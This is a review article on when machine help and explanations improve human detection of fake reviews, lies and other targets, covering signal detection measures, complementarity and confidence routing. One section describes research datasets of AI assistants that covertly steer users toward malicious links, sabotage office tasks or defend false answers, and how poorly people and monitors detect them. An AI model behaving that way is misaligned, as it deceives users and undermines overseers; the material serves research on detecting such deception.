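# When machine-generated explanations help people detect things, and when they do not

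## Detection tasks, machine explanations and what counts as an improvement

In a detection task, a person decides, case by case, whether something is present or which of a few classes a case belongs to. Examples include judging whether a witness is lying, a scan shows a tumour, a payment is fraudulent or a news claim is false. Machines have helped with such decisions for decades, at first mostly through alarms that came with no explanation. From the mid-2010s, a research field called explainable AI developed around material that explains a machine's answer, such as highlighted words, heatmaps over images and, more recently, paragraphs of reasons from large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text). Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether these explanations make people better at detecting things, partly because they counted different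 things as an improvement.

### One review and the help a reader could get

*Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) includes two glowing reviews of the same Chicago hotel, one real and one invented. The first writer calls the rooms modern and the service first class, and says the sights and restaurants are within walking distance. The second writer describes an anniversary stay with a husband, mentions a love of shopping, puts BEAUTIFUL in capitals and says, "We knew as soon as we arrived we made the right choice!"

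The second is the fake. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote it for a dollar, under instructions to imagine a job in the hotel's marketing department and a boss who wanted a convincing review. Ott and colleagues bought 400 such reviews and matched them with 400 from TripAdvisor for the same 20 hotels. (They had to assume that the TripAdvisor reviews were honest, and threw out those by first-time reviewers as the likeliest plants.)

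The simplest help a machine could give someone reading the second review is the verdict "deceptive". It could also show a confidence figure, which applies to this review and changes from case to case, or an accuracy figure, which describes the machine's record over many reviews and stays the same for all of them. The two are easy to confuse. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) gave people machine help with an enlarged version of the same set of reviews, and one of their screens stated the verdict and an accuracy of about 87%.

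A case explanation accounts for the verdict on one review. The machine in that experiment was a linear classifier, which learns a weight for each word from labelled reviews and labels a new review by adding up the weights of its words. The screen highlighted the ten words with the largest weights. In some versions, Lai and Tan left out the verdict and did not show which class each word counted towards, so that the colours would not reveal the answer. They also tried showing two similar reviews, one from each class. A language model could instead write a paragraph saying, for example, that the review gushes and describes little of the room. That reads more like a reason than ten highlighted words do, but the model generates it as text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the verdict.

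Evidence-only help gives people evidence without a verdict or the machine's reasoning. For a review, the evidence might be a booking record or the other reviews from the same account. It can settle cases that the text cannot. Someone can copy a genuine review word for word and post it as their own, as Lai and Tan point out, and reading alone cannot distinguish the copy from the original. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* that AI-written product reviews leave platforms without trustworthy purchase verification open to fraud on an industrial scale.

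The remaining possibility is a general rule, or hypothesis, about what tends to separate the classes. For hotel reviews, one candidate is that fake reviews are less specific about where things are. The reader gets no verdict and has to apply the rule. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use the term hypothesis-driven decision support for help of this broad sort, in which the machine supplies information without a prediction.

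### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

The effect of any help shows up in the number of hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a fake review that the reader labels fake, a miss is a fake review that the reader labels genuine, and a false alarm is a genuine review that the reader labels fake. Ott and colleagues asked three student volunteers to judge 80 fake and 80 genuine reviews without any help. They also built an artificial judge that labeled a review fake whenever at least one of the students had.

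| Judge | Hits (of 80 fakes) | Misses | False alarms (of 80 genuine) | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 29 | 51 | 10 | 61.9% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Student 2 | 15 | 65 | 4 | 56.9% | 0.76 | 1.27 |
| Student 3 | 29 | 51 | 24 | 53.1% | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| "Fake" if any student said so | 49 | 31 | 32 | 60.6% | 0.54 | −0.02 |

The last two columns are calculated from the counts. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a detector separates targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily it says "yes". It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of fakes caught, F is the share of genuine reviews wrongly flagged, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence the detector requires before saying "yes", and equals −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A criterion of zero is neutral,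 and higher values mean the detector is more reluctant to say "yes".

Students 1 and 2 separated the reviews about equally well, but Student 2's accuracy was five points lower because they were extremely reluctant to call a review fake, flagging only 19 of 160. Students 1 and 3 would look equal if only hits were counted, but Student 3 had more false alarms, with 24. The artificial judge had an almost neutral criterion and caught far more fakes than any student, but it also had 32 false alarms and a lower sensitivity than the best student. These comparisons are rough because there were only 80 reviews of each kind, and by the usual statistical test only Student 1 beat chance.

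Half of the reviews in that test were fake. Outside the laboratory, the base rate, the share of cases in which the target is present, is usually much lower. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study which estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms is likely to be fake. Suppose Student 1 kept the same rates of hits and false alarms on 1,000 reviews, of which 100 are fake. The student would catch about 36 fakes and wrongly flag about 113 genuine reviews, so about one flag in four would be right, compared with three in four in the test. Accuracy would still rise to 82%, but somebody who labelled every review genuine would score 90%. A machine that is right on 87% of fakes and 87% of genuine reviews would also flag more genuine reviews than fakes in that thousand, 117 compared with 87.

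### How well people do without help

Three students are a small sample, but other people also have difficulty detecting deception. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell strangers' lies from truths in real time, without training or aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Their mean d′, a measure of how well they distinguished lies from truths, was 0.24, where 0 is chance.

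There is little sign that the average hides situations in which people detect lies well. No group averaged above 73%, and the spread between studies was about 4.5 percentage points once Bond and DePaulo allowed for sampling error. Where people caught more lies, they usually disbelieved more truths as well, so the studies differed mostly in how readily people judged something to be a lie, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. People were right about 50.5% of the time with silent video and 54% with sound and picture. Their overall advantage over chance is small, but relative to the variation between judges it is larger than most effects that social psychologists study, so people have some ability that a machine could add to.

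Professional experience does not appear to make people better at detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. People's confidence in their judgements was also not significantly related to their accuracy, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on users to know when they need help.

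Results for AI-generated content are similar, but the data are patchier. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them the researchers expressed no confidence that people could beat chance, and in six they concluded that people could. Accuracy was statistically above chance in all three results on synthetic voices, three of seven on images, and two of 24 on text. Ramos did not compute a pooled effect because the studies differed too much. Many had so few raters, sometimes two, five or eight, that a failure to beat chance is weak evidence about people in general.

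Accuracy was also near chance for product reviews. Participants in the study by Meng and colleagues correctly classified 50.8% of real and AI-written reviews, being too suspicious of praise and too easily taken in by fake complaints. But accuracy can be higher. In one small experiment in the review by Ramos, with 21 women as participants, accuracy was 85% among those who knew that their chat partner might be a machine and 52% among those who did not. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who used language models daily for their own writing identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could name the cues they had used.

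Some machines do better than people. The best classifier that Ott and colleagues trained was right on nearly 90% of their hotel reviews. But it had been trained on labelled examples of the same kind of review, and Lai and Tan warn against treating such a figure as a general ability to detect deception. Language models without that training perform much more like people. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 statements from five collections, including hotel reviews, and accuracy was 54.6%. When the models had access to the literature on one of seven theories of deception, accuracy was 54.5%. The share of statements they labelled truthful ranged from 32% to 88%, depending on the theory. In the table's terms, the criterion varied widely while sensitivity stayed about the same. In Meng and colleagues' tests on AI-written product reviews,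 language models also did no better than people.

### When people improve and the machine alone would still do better

Lai and Tan's machine correctly labelled 87% of the reviews it had not seen before. They recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers for each version of the screen. Each worker judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Workers without help were right 51.1% of the time, while those shown the machine's verdict and a statement of its accuracy were right 74.6% of the time.

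The assistance gain is people's accuracy with the help minus their accuracy without it. In the hotel experiment it was 23.5 percentage points, a large gain, but the assisted workers were still 12.4 points less accurate than the machine alone. Complementarity is a stricter standard, which requires the person and the machine together to do better than either does alone. Ferrario and colleagues define it in terms of errors on a given set of cases. If L is the error rate, complementarity holds when L(team) < min{L(person), L(machine)}. The hotel experiment did not meet this standard, because the machine alone had the lowest error rate of the three.

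People helped by a machine commonly do better than they would alone but worse than the machine alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies that had reported success for explanations. In one, on guessing people's income category, participants scored 65% alone and 73% with help, and the machine scored 75%. In another, on nutrition, the figures were 46%, 74% and 75%. Every study in their table showed the same order. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, describe this as the usual finding for strong machines. They attribute the chance of outperforming the machine to differences between the partners, either in what each knows (a radiologist can talk to the patient) or in how each processes the same information.

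The right standard depends on whether the machine could decide alone. Lai and Tan consider decisions that law or ethics reserves for people, such as whether a government may block supposed fake news. For these decisions, the relevant measure is the assistance gain. If the decision can be automated, using a team that scores below its machine adds both errors and expense. Complementarity does not guarantee quality, however. Ferrario and colleagues observe that two bad detectors can achieve it by being slightly less bad together. The definition also ignores how much time and effort the improvement takes.

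The benefit of an explanation should also be measured against showing the machine's verdict alone. Lai and Tan found that people reached 61.9% accuracy when they saw only the verdict, with no statement of the machine's accuracy, and 72.5% when they saw the verdict with a heatmap of influential words. So 10.6 of the 21.4 points gained over no help came with the heatmap. But the machine was so much more accurate than its users that almost anything that led them to follow it more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the highlighted words.

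### Following too much and following too little

Over-reliance means following the machine when it is wrong and the person would have been right alone. Under-reliance means not following the machine when it is right and the person is wrong. Both depend on what the person would have decided without help, so how often people agree with the machine cannot establish either one. A person who agrees with a correct verdict may have reached it without help.

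The two ideas come from research on automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which become frequent when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering the base rate. In the example of the thousand hotel reviews, the machine is right on 87% of all reviews, but more than half of its flags are wrong. A moderator who notices this has some reason to stop looking at the flags.

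*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, an attitude that inclines people to rely on automation. Trust can exceed or fall short of what the automation can do, and Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See advised aiming for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and recommended, among other things, showing operators the automation's intermediate results in a form they can follow.

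They also used the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. A reader who puts 87% trust in the hotel classifier on every review is right about its average accuracy but has no resolution, and so cannot tell which verdicts to overrule.

### The argument for explanations

An explanation is supposed to help a person tell when to trust a model's prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then use their own knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction. Bansal and colleagues describe the same hope that people will learn when to trust a suggestion and when to be sceptical, for instance because the explanation makes no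 sense.

Ribeiro and colleagues also built a method, LIME, that produces such lists for any classifier. For a given text, LIME makes many variants by deleting words at random, records the classifier's output on each, and gives the most weight to the variants closest to the original. It then fits a simple model g to mimic the classifier f near the original text, by minimising L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures the mismatch between f and g, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω penalises complexity, which keeps the list to a few words. The weights that g assigns to those words are the explanation. They approximate the classifier around this one text and may not hold for another.

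One example in the LIME paper is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone who saw the explanation could see this problem, which was not apparent from the accuracy figure.

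That success was in judging a model, whereas a person on a detection task has to judge individual cases. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trust in a model from trust in a single prediction. An engineer who sees absurd words in an explanation can repair the classifier. A reader deciding about one review needs the explanation to look worse when the verdict is wrong than when it is right. This is much more demanding, because the explanation has to reflect what the machine actually computed, and the machine's errors have to come with reasons that look bad.

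Readers also need to know enough about the task to recognize a bad explanation. This seems to me the condition least likely to hold in deception detection. The doctor knows about flu, but the workers in the hotel experiment judged 51.1% of reviews correctly without help. Lai and Tan describe some of the signals that a classifier picks up in fake reviews as "unsalient and counterintuitive". Someone who doesn't know that invented reviews tend to be vague about layout cannot tell whether a highlighted "location" is a good reason or a bad one.

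An experiment can test the hope that explanations help people judge whether a machine's verdict is right. One group sees only the verdict, another sees the verdict with an explanation, and the results are counted separately for right and wrong verdicts. If readers can tell good reasons from bad, those who see the explanation should accept fewer of the wrong verdicts without rejecting more of the right ones. If they accept more of both, the explanation has only made the machine more persuasive, and whether accuracy goes up or down will depend on how often the machine is right.

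## Estimating how much a person and a machine could gain together

Before anyone designs a screen or an explanation, researchers can estimate the most that a person and a machine could achieve together. They need a set of labelled cases, the machine's answer on each, and the answers of people who worked without help. The simplest method is to count the cases that only the person, only the machine, both, or neither got right.

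### Who is right on which cases

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) made this count in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* for a mixture of exam questions, fact-finding, long reading passages and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The machine, a small 2025 OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the 952 test items, and the human raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. On 8.9% of items, only the people were right. If all three figures describe the same items, the other cells in the table follow by subtraction.

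| Share of items | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 41.0% | 8.9% | 49.9% |
| People wrong | 27.9% | 22.2% | 50.1% |
| Total | 68.9% | 31.1% | 100% |

The 8.9% is the most that people could add to the machine's 68.9% accuracy. Someone who always chose the right answer when either the person or the machine had it would score 68.9 + 8.9 = 77.8%.

The two accuracy figures alone do not determine this limit, because they are consistent with people always or never being right when the machine was wrong. If the errors had been unrelated, people would have been right and the machine wrong on 0.499 × 0.311, or 15.5%, of items. The actual share was lower, partly because some datasets were hard for everyone. But calculating the expected share dataset by dataset gives 12%, which is still too high, so people and the machine tended to fail on the same questions.

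A count like this can also set the limit too high, especially when there are only two possible answers. Suppose one judge calls every hotel review fake and another calls every review genuine. They are never wrong on the same review, so a perfect referee would score 100%. But neither judge can tell the reviews apart, so a real referee could only guess which one to believe. The hotel experiment by Lai and Tan has a milder version of this problem. If the errors of their machine (87% right) and of people without help (51.1% right) were unrelated, people would be right and the machine wrong on about 6.6% of reviews, which puts the limit at nearly 94%. Almost all of that 6.6% would be lucky guesses. One check is to give the same cases to a second group of people and see whether they get the same ones right, which is more likely if the first group's answers came from knowledge rather than luck.

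The limit can be too low when people and machines exchange ideas instead of just choosing between two answers. Hemmer and colleagues divide the potential gain into an "inherent" part, which comes from picking the better of the two answers in each case, and a "collaborative" part, which comes from joint decisions that are better than either individual one. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found some collaborative gain in a tournament where experienced trivia players worked with AI teammates. The teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of the cases in which neither the players nor the AI had it at first. A yes-or-no detection task leaves less room for such gains, because when both parties are wrong they have given the same answer, and no disagreement prompts them to look again.

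### The ideal combination of two detectors

Counting right and wrong answers leaves out how sure the person and the machine were. A reader or a classifier may be almost certain that a review is fake, or may only lean that way. Signal detection theory represents the strength of a detector's evidence that the target is present as a number. It assumes that the numbers for fake and genuine reviews form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The theory's measure d′ is the distance between the centres of these curves, in standard deviations.

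If the person has a sensitivity of d₁ and the machine has d₂, the best possible weighted sum of their two numbers has a sensitivity given by

d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂)/(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation of their errors, meaning how strongly the two numbers tend to stray in the same direction from what is typical for that class. Anyone estimating ρ should calculate it separately for fake and genuine reviews, since across all reviews two good detectors would agree simply because both can tell fake from genuine.

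A person with a d′ of 1.0 would classify 69% of reviews correctly, and a machine with a d′ of 1.5 would classify 77% correctly, if half the reviews were fake and both used neutral criteria.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Combined d′ | Accuracy of the pair | Gain over the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 81.6% | 4.3 points |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 79.3% | 2.0 points |
| 0.50 | 1.53 | 77.8% | 0.4 points |
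| 0.67 | 1.50 | 77.3% | none |

The gain runs out because the person's evidence gets less weight as the correlation between the two parties' errors, ρ, rises. The ideal weight on the person's evidence is proportional to d₁ − ρd₂, and the weight on the machine's to d₂ − ρd₁. When errors are unrelated, each party's evidence is weighted in proportion to its sensitivity. When ρ reaches d₁/d₂, which is 0.67 in this example, the person's weight falls to zero because their evidence adds nothing to the machine's. At higher correlations, the formula yields gains again only by giving the person's evidence a negative weight. The pair would have to treat a reader's suspicion as a sign that the review is genuine, to cancel an error they share. This would require a very exact estimate of ρ and is probably impractical for a fraud desk.

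The formula also corrects for the lucky guesses in the hotel experiment. With a neutral criterion, 87% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 2.25 and 51.1% to about 0.06. Even with unrelated errors, the ideal combination of the two is still 87% accurate, instead of the 94% from the count. A reader as sensitive as the best student in the study by Ott and colleagues, whose d′ was 0.80, could raise accuracy to about 88.4%.

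Differences this small are hard to estimate from small samples. If the correlation measured on 100 cases is 0.5, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65. In the example above, the gain would be 1.2 points at one end of that range and zero at the other.

### Adding a machine or adding a second person

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues extended this reasoning to tasks with many possible answers and to people who express confidence only roughly. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as bear, oven and bicycle, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers did the same task and produced a probability for every class.

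The model used by Steyvers and colleagues assumes that the person and the machine each form a hidden score for every class. The scores come from a joint normal distribution, with a higher average for the true class and a correlation between the person's scores and the machine's. These hidden scores determine the person's answer and confidence rating and the machine's probabilities, which can be observed. Steyvers and colleagues fitted the model to images with known labels, then used it to work out the most probable class for new images. A pair's theoretical accuracy rises with a single quantity, which has the same form as the formula above. Nobody in the experiment saw the machine's answers. The model combined them with the person's, so the results describe what a well-built procedure can achieve, and a person looking at the machine's answers on a screen might do much worse.

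The errors of people and machines overlapped only partly. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two machines. A second opinion from a machine can therefore be worth more than one from a person. By the formula, a reader with a d′ of 1.0 would be 69.1% accurate alone, 70.6% accurate when paired with an equally good reader at a correlation of 0.7, and 72.5% accurate when paired with an equally good machine at a correlation of 0.4.

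Steyvers and colleagues used a different test of complementarity from the one used so far, in which a person paired with a machine had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. The mixed pair did so only when the person and the machine performed at similar levels. One of the classifiers, AlexNet, was weak enough that pairing it with a person did not always beat pairing two people. With correlations of 0.4 and 0.7, the formula implies that the mixed pair passes the test when the machine's d′ is between roughly 0.8 and 1.3 times the person's. If the errors of people and machines were completely unrelated, that range would widen to between 0.4 and 2.4 times.

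On the most distorted images, including people's confidence ratings raised the full model's accuracy from 73.8% to 74.8%. Without the machine's probabilities, its accuracy was 70.1%. The one-point gain from the ratings is worthwhile because asking people whether their confidence is low, medium or high takes almost no effort.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Bayesian model with a logistic regression. The regression multiplies each answer by the confidence of the person or model that gave it, and learns from labelled cases how much weight to give each of them. Yáñez and colleagues tested it on a task in which neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models from 2023 had to tell a real abstract from one with altered results. Adding a person improved every team of models, although the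 models were slightly better than the people. Without the confidence scores, the person no longer helped reliably. The researchers chose models and test items that kept the gap between people and machines small, because they expected that a person could add little to a much better machine.

Both methods need labelled cases from the same stream as future cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that Steyvers and colleagues' theory assumes known parameters, and argues that uncertainty about those parameters makes complementarity harder to achieve in practice.

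### How much of the possible gain people achieve

People who combine a machine's judgement with their own usually miss much of the possible gain. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) provides the clearest measurements. Participants sorted images of random orange and blue dots by their dominant colour, which on average made up 52% of the dots. A cover story presented the images as mineral samples and the aid as a chemical test. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time. In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number showing the strength of its evidence.

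The conditions were favourable because the simulated aid's errors were independent of the participants' errors, and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. In the first experiment, they were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. The aid alone would have scored 93%, and an ideal combination of the two about 96%. Across all three experiments, the aid raised d′ by 0.54, but it was still 1.00 below the ideal, so participants obtained roughly a third of the available gain.

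Bartlett and McCarley compared this performance with seven rules for combining two judgements.

| Rule | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight both parties' evidence by sensitivity (the ideal) | 1.00 |
| Weight both parties' evidence equally | 0.92 |
| Adjust one's own criterion ideally after each yes-or-no verdict | 0.69 |
| Answer "blue" only if both parties do | 0.46 |
| Leave every case to the better party | 0.29 |
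| When the two disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | 0.11 |
| When the two disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

Participants did worse than if they had always left the decision to whichever was better, the person or the machine. Weighting the two equally would have come close to the ideal, so not knowing the exact weights cannot explain much of the loss. Showing participants the evidence numbers made no detectable difference. The gain in d′ was 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments that showed them, and 0.55 in the one that did not.

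The sixth rule predicts performance fairly well, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers use it for rough forecasts. The designer multiplies the aid's hit rate by its reliability, multiplies the person's hit rate by one minus that reliability, and adds the two products. The designer then does the same for false alarms and converts the results to d′. But participants probably did not follow this rule. Their answers in this task better fit a model in which they shifted their criterion in the direction of the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as they should have, given how good the aid was.

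The same group later found similar inefficiency in a more realistic setting, in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley varied the format of the aid's cues, but people depended on the aid to the same degree and the inefficiency remained.

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people come close to the ideal when an aid is barely better than chance and fall far short of it when the aid is reliable. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that compared aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability, explains that the ideal way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it. For a person with a d′ of 2.0, an independent aid that is right 60% of the time could raise d′ only to 2.06, so someone who ignores it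 loses almost nothing. People in the thesis still performed better with the more reliable aids, so the share of the possible gain that people realise is a poor guide to choosing an aid.

Even with explanations, people and machines can fall short of what they could gain together. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed 65,840 answers from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw a machine's advice with explanations. The teams achieved only 21–38% of the gain they would have made by choosing perfectly between the person's answer and the machine's. On every item where the machine was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people alone.

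In contrast, Riedl and Weidmann found that people who could converse with a language model about problems in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning improved even on questions the model could not solve alone. The model was either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. Conversation can break these problems into steps, and it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to judging whether a review is fake.

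### Sending the doubtful cases to people

If people are bad at combining their own judgements with the machine's, a system can decide who answers each case. Confidence routing accepts the machine's answer when its confidence is high and sends the other cases to people. This works only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong and people do better than the machine on the cases they receive.

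Xu and colleagues tested this with 1,886 items from nine existing sources. They dropped one source of 300 factual questions from the routing tests because the machine was right on 98.3% of its test items. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 items to set the routing rules and the other 60% to test them. These test items are the 952 in the first table. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and they took its most frequent answer as the machine's answer. The human answers came from 420 online raters who had experience evaluating AI output but no particular expertise in the subjects.

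Three of the sources concerned deception. In Hidden Agenda, a tutoring assistant may be trying to get the user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does office work and may also be carrying out sabotage. In Web of Lies, an assistant may be defending false answers to factual questions. The raters judged whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious.

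Before routing, Xu and colleagues adjusted the confidence figures to match observed accuracy. They then tried several rules, the simplest of which used the machine's answer above a confidence threshold and the people's answer below it. The table shows results for a rule that used the people's answer only when their confidence was above one threshold and the machine's was below another.

| Source | Test items | People | Machine | With routing |
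|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (fact-finding) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY (long passages) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
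| Web of Lies (deception) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

Routing added 0.4 percentage points, or four items out of 952. The people alone were right on about 85. No other routing rule did better on the full test set.

The confidence scores were the main obstacle on the deception tasks. A confidence score can be correct on average and still be useless for routing. A machine that reports 77% confidence on every case and is right on 77% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. The usual measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for a coin toss. Xu and colleagues calculated this for 39 versions of the confidence score. The best reached 0.81 on a mixed set of 191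 items, but all were close to 0.5 on the 306 deception items. Recalibration cannot fix this, because it adjusts the scores without adding any information about which answers are right.

Gor and colleagues found the same problem in their trivia tournament. When the players and an AI teammate disagreed, choosing between them by the AI's stated confidence did little better than chance. Routing can change the result only when they disagree, so a score that looks good over all cases may still fail on disagreements. The players had more success with a cruder method available in one part of the game, which was to silence an AI teammate for the remaining questions. They did this more often on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams gained points this way, and they captured 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect timing.

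The deception results also suggest that routing cases by type might work. In Hidden Agenda, people caught assistants that steered the conversation to obtain personal details, while the machine caught technical threats such as disguised links. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, and the machine detected actions that departed from the task's specification. Because of these differences, Xu and colleagues consider deception detection a promising field for complementarity. However, they found the patterns by reading a small number of disagreements after the fact, so a routing rule based on them would need testing on new transcripts.

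The SHADE-Arena results also call for caution because about two thirds of the transcripts were labelled deceptive, so someone who called every transcript suspicious would have scored about 67%, well above both the people and the machine. People and machine disagreed on 60% of the items, but as with the two hotel judges, a lot of disagreement can arise because one party calls items suspicious more readily. The labels may also be part of the problem, since a transcript counted as innocent if the agent did its official task but did not complete the sabotage, which could include agents that tried and failed.

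### Help on the hardest cases

Xu and colleagues then tried to help people do better on the cases that routing would send them. They took the 191 items on which the machine was least confident within each source, and 122 of them were in the test set. On these, unaided individual raters were right 28.4% of the time and the machine was right 37.7% of the time.

One method showed raters the machine's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose to 38.3%, just above the machine's own accuracy. On items the machine got right, it rose by 17.4 points, from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the machine got wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance, and 61% of answers did follow a suggestion when the machine was wrong. But on average, people were no less accurate on those items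 than they had been without help. The two gains also have wide, overlapping margins of error. The figures do support the conclusion that most of the benefit came from adopting right answers, and that people showed little ability to catch wrong ones.

The suggestions seem to have helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for instance by pointing to something in a long passage. They did harm on some tedious items, where raters who saw them took a shortcut instead of reasoning carefully, as raters working alone had.

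The other method split each question into about nine smaller ones. The machine answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the machine combined the answers. This helped with questions that required several look-ups. On FACTS Search, accuracy on the hard items rose from 45% to 55%, compared with 30% for the machine. But on the deception tasks, the method got all 17 items wrong. In one transcript, a tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The machine divided the problem into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, so nobody was asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This is a fault in how the machine divided the task, and Xu and colleagues propose instructions that keep the original question in view.

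The study doesn't establish how well routing could work elsewhere. All the raters were laypeople, who might add little on graduate science questions. They could use the internet and other AI tools, so some of their "unaided" answers may have had machine help. The study tested only one model, and other models may make different errors. Its statistical power to detect a gain of 0.4 points was 5.4%, barely above the test's 5% false-positive rate. Xu and colleagues had planned the sample around a larger effect from a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which routing raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

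### What happens to the limit as machines improve

A person can raise a machine's accuracy by at most the share of cases the machine gets wrong. As that share shrinks, the person also has to be more selective about overriding the machine. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows this with arithmetic for yes-or-no decisions. The final accuracy equals the machine's accuracy, plus the share of cases the person rightly overrides, minus the share they wrongly override. So more than half of all overrides must be right for the person to improve on the machine. If the machine is right with probability p, the person must be more than p/(1 − p) times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one.

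The following table applies this rule and the combination formula to a person whose d′ stays at 1.0 while the machine's rises.

| Machine's d′ | Machine alone | Ideal pair, unrelated errors | Correlation at which the gain vanishes | How many times as often the person must override wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.3% | 81.6% | 0.67 | 3.4 |
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 0.50 | 5.3 |
| 3.0 | 93.3% | 94.3% | 0.33 | 14 |
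| 4.0 | 97.7% | 98.0% | 0.25 | 43 |

At the bottom of the table, a person who is still well above chance can add only 0.3 points under perfect conditions, and a moderate overlap in errors would remove that gain. This fits a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combinations of people and machines tended to gain where people alone were better than the machine and to lose where the machine was better.

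*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that a person who used a machine's information ideally would always benefit from a better machine, although experts and people whose own information overlaps with the machine's would benefit less. A better machine can therefore increase the assistance gain while removing the chance of complementarity.

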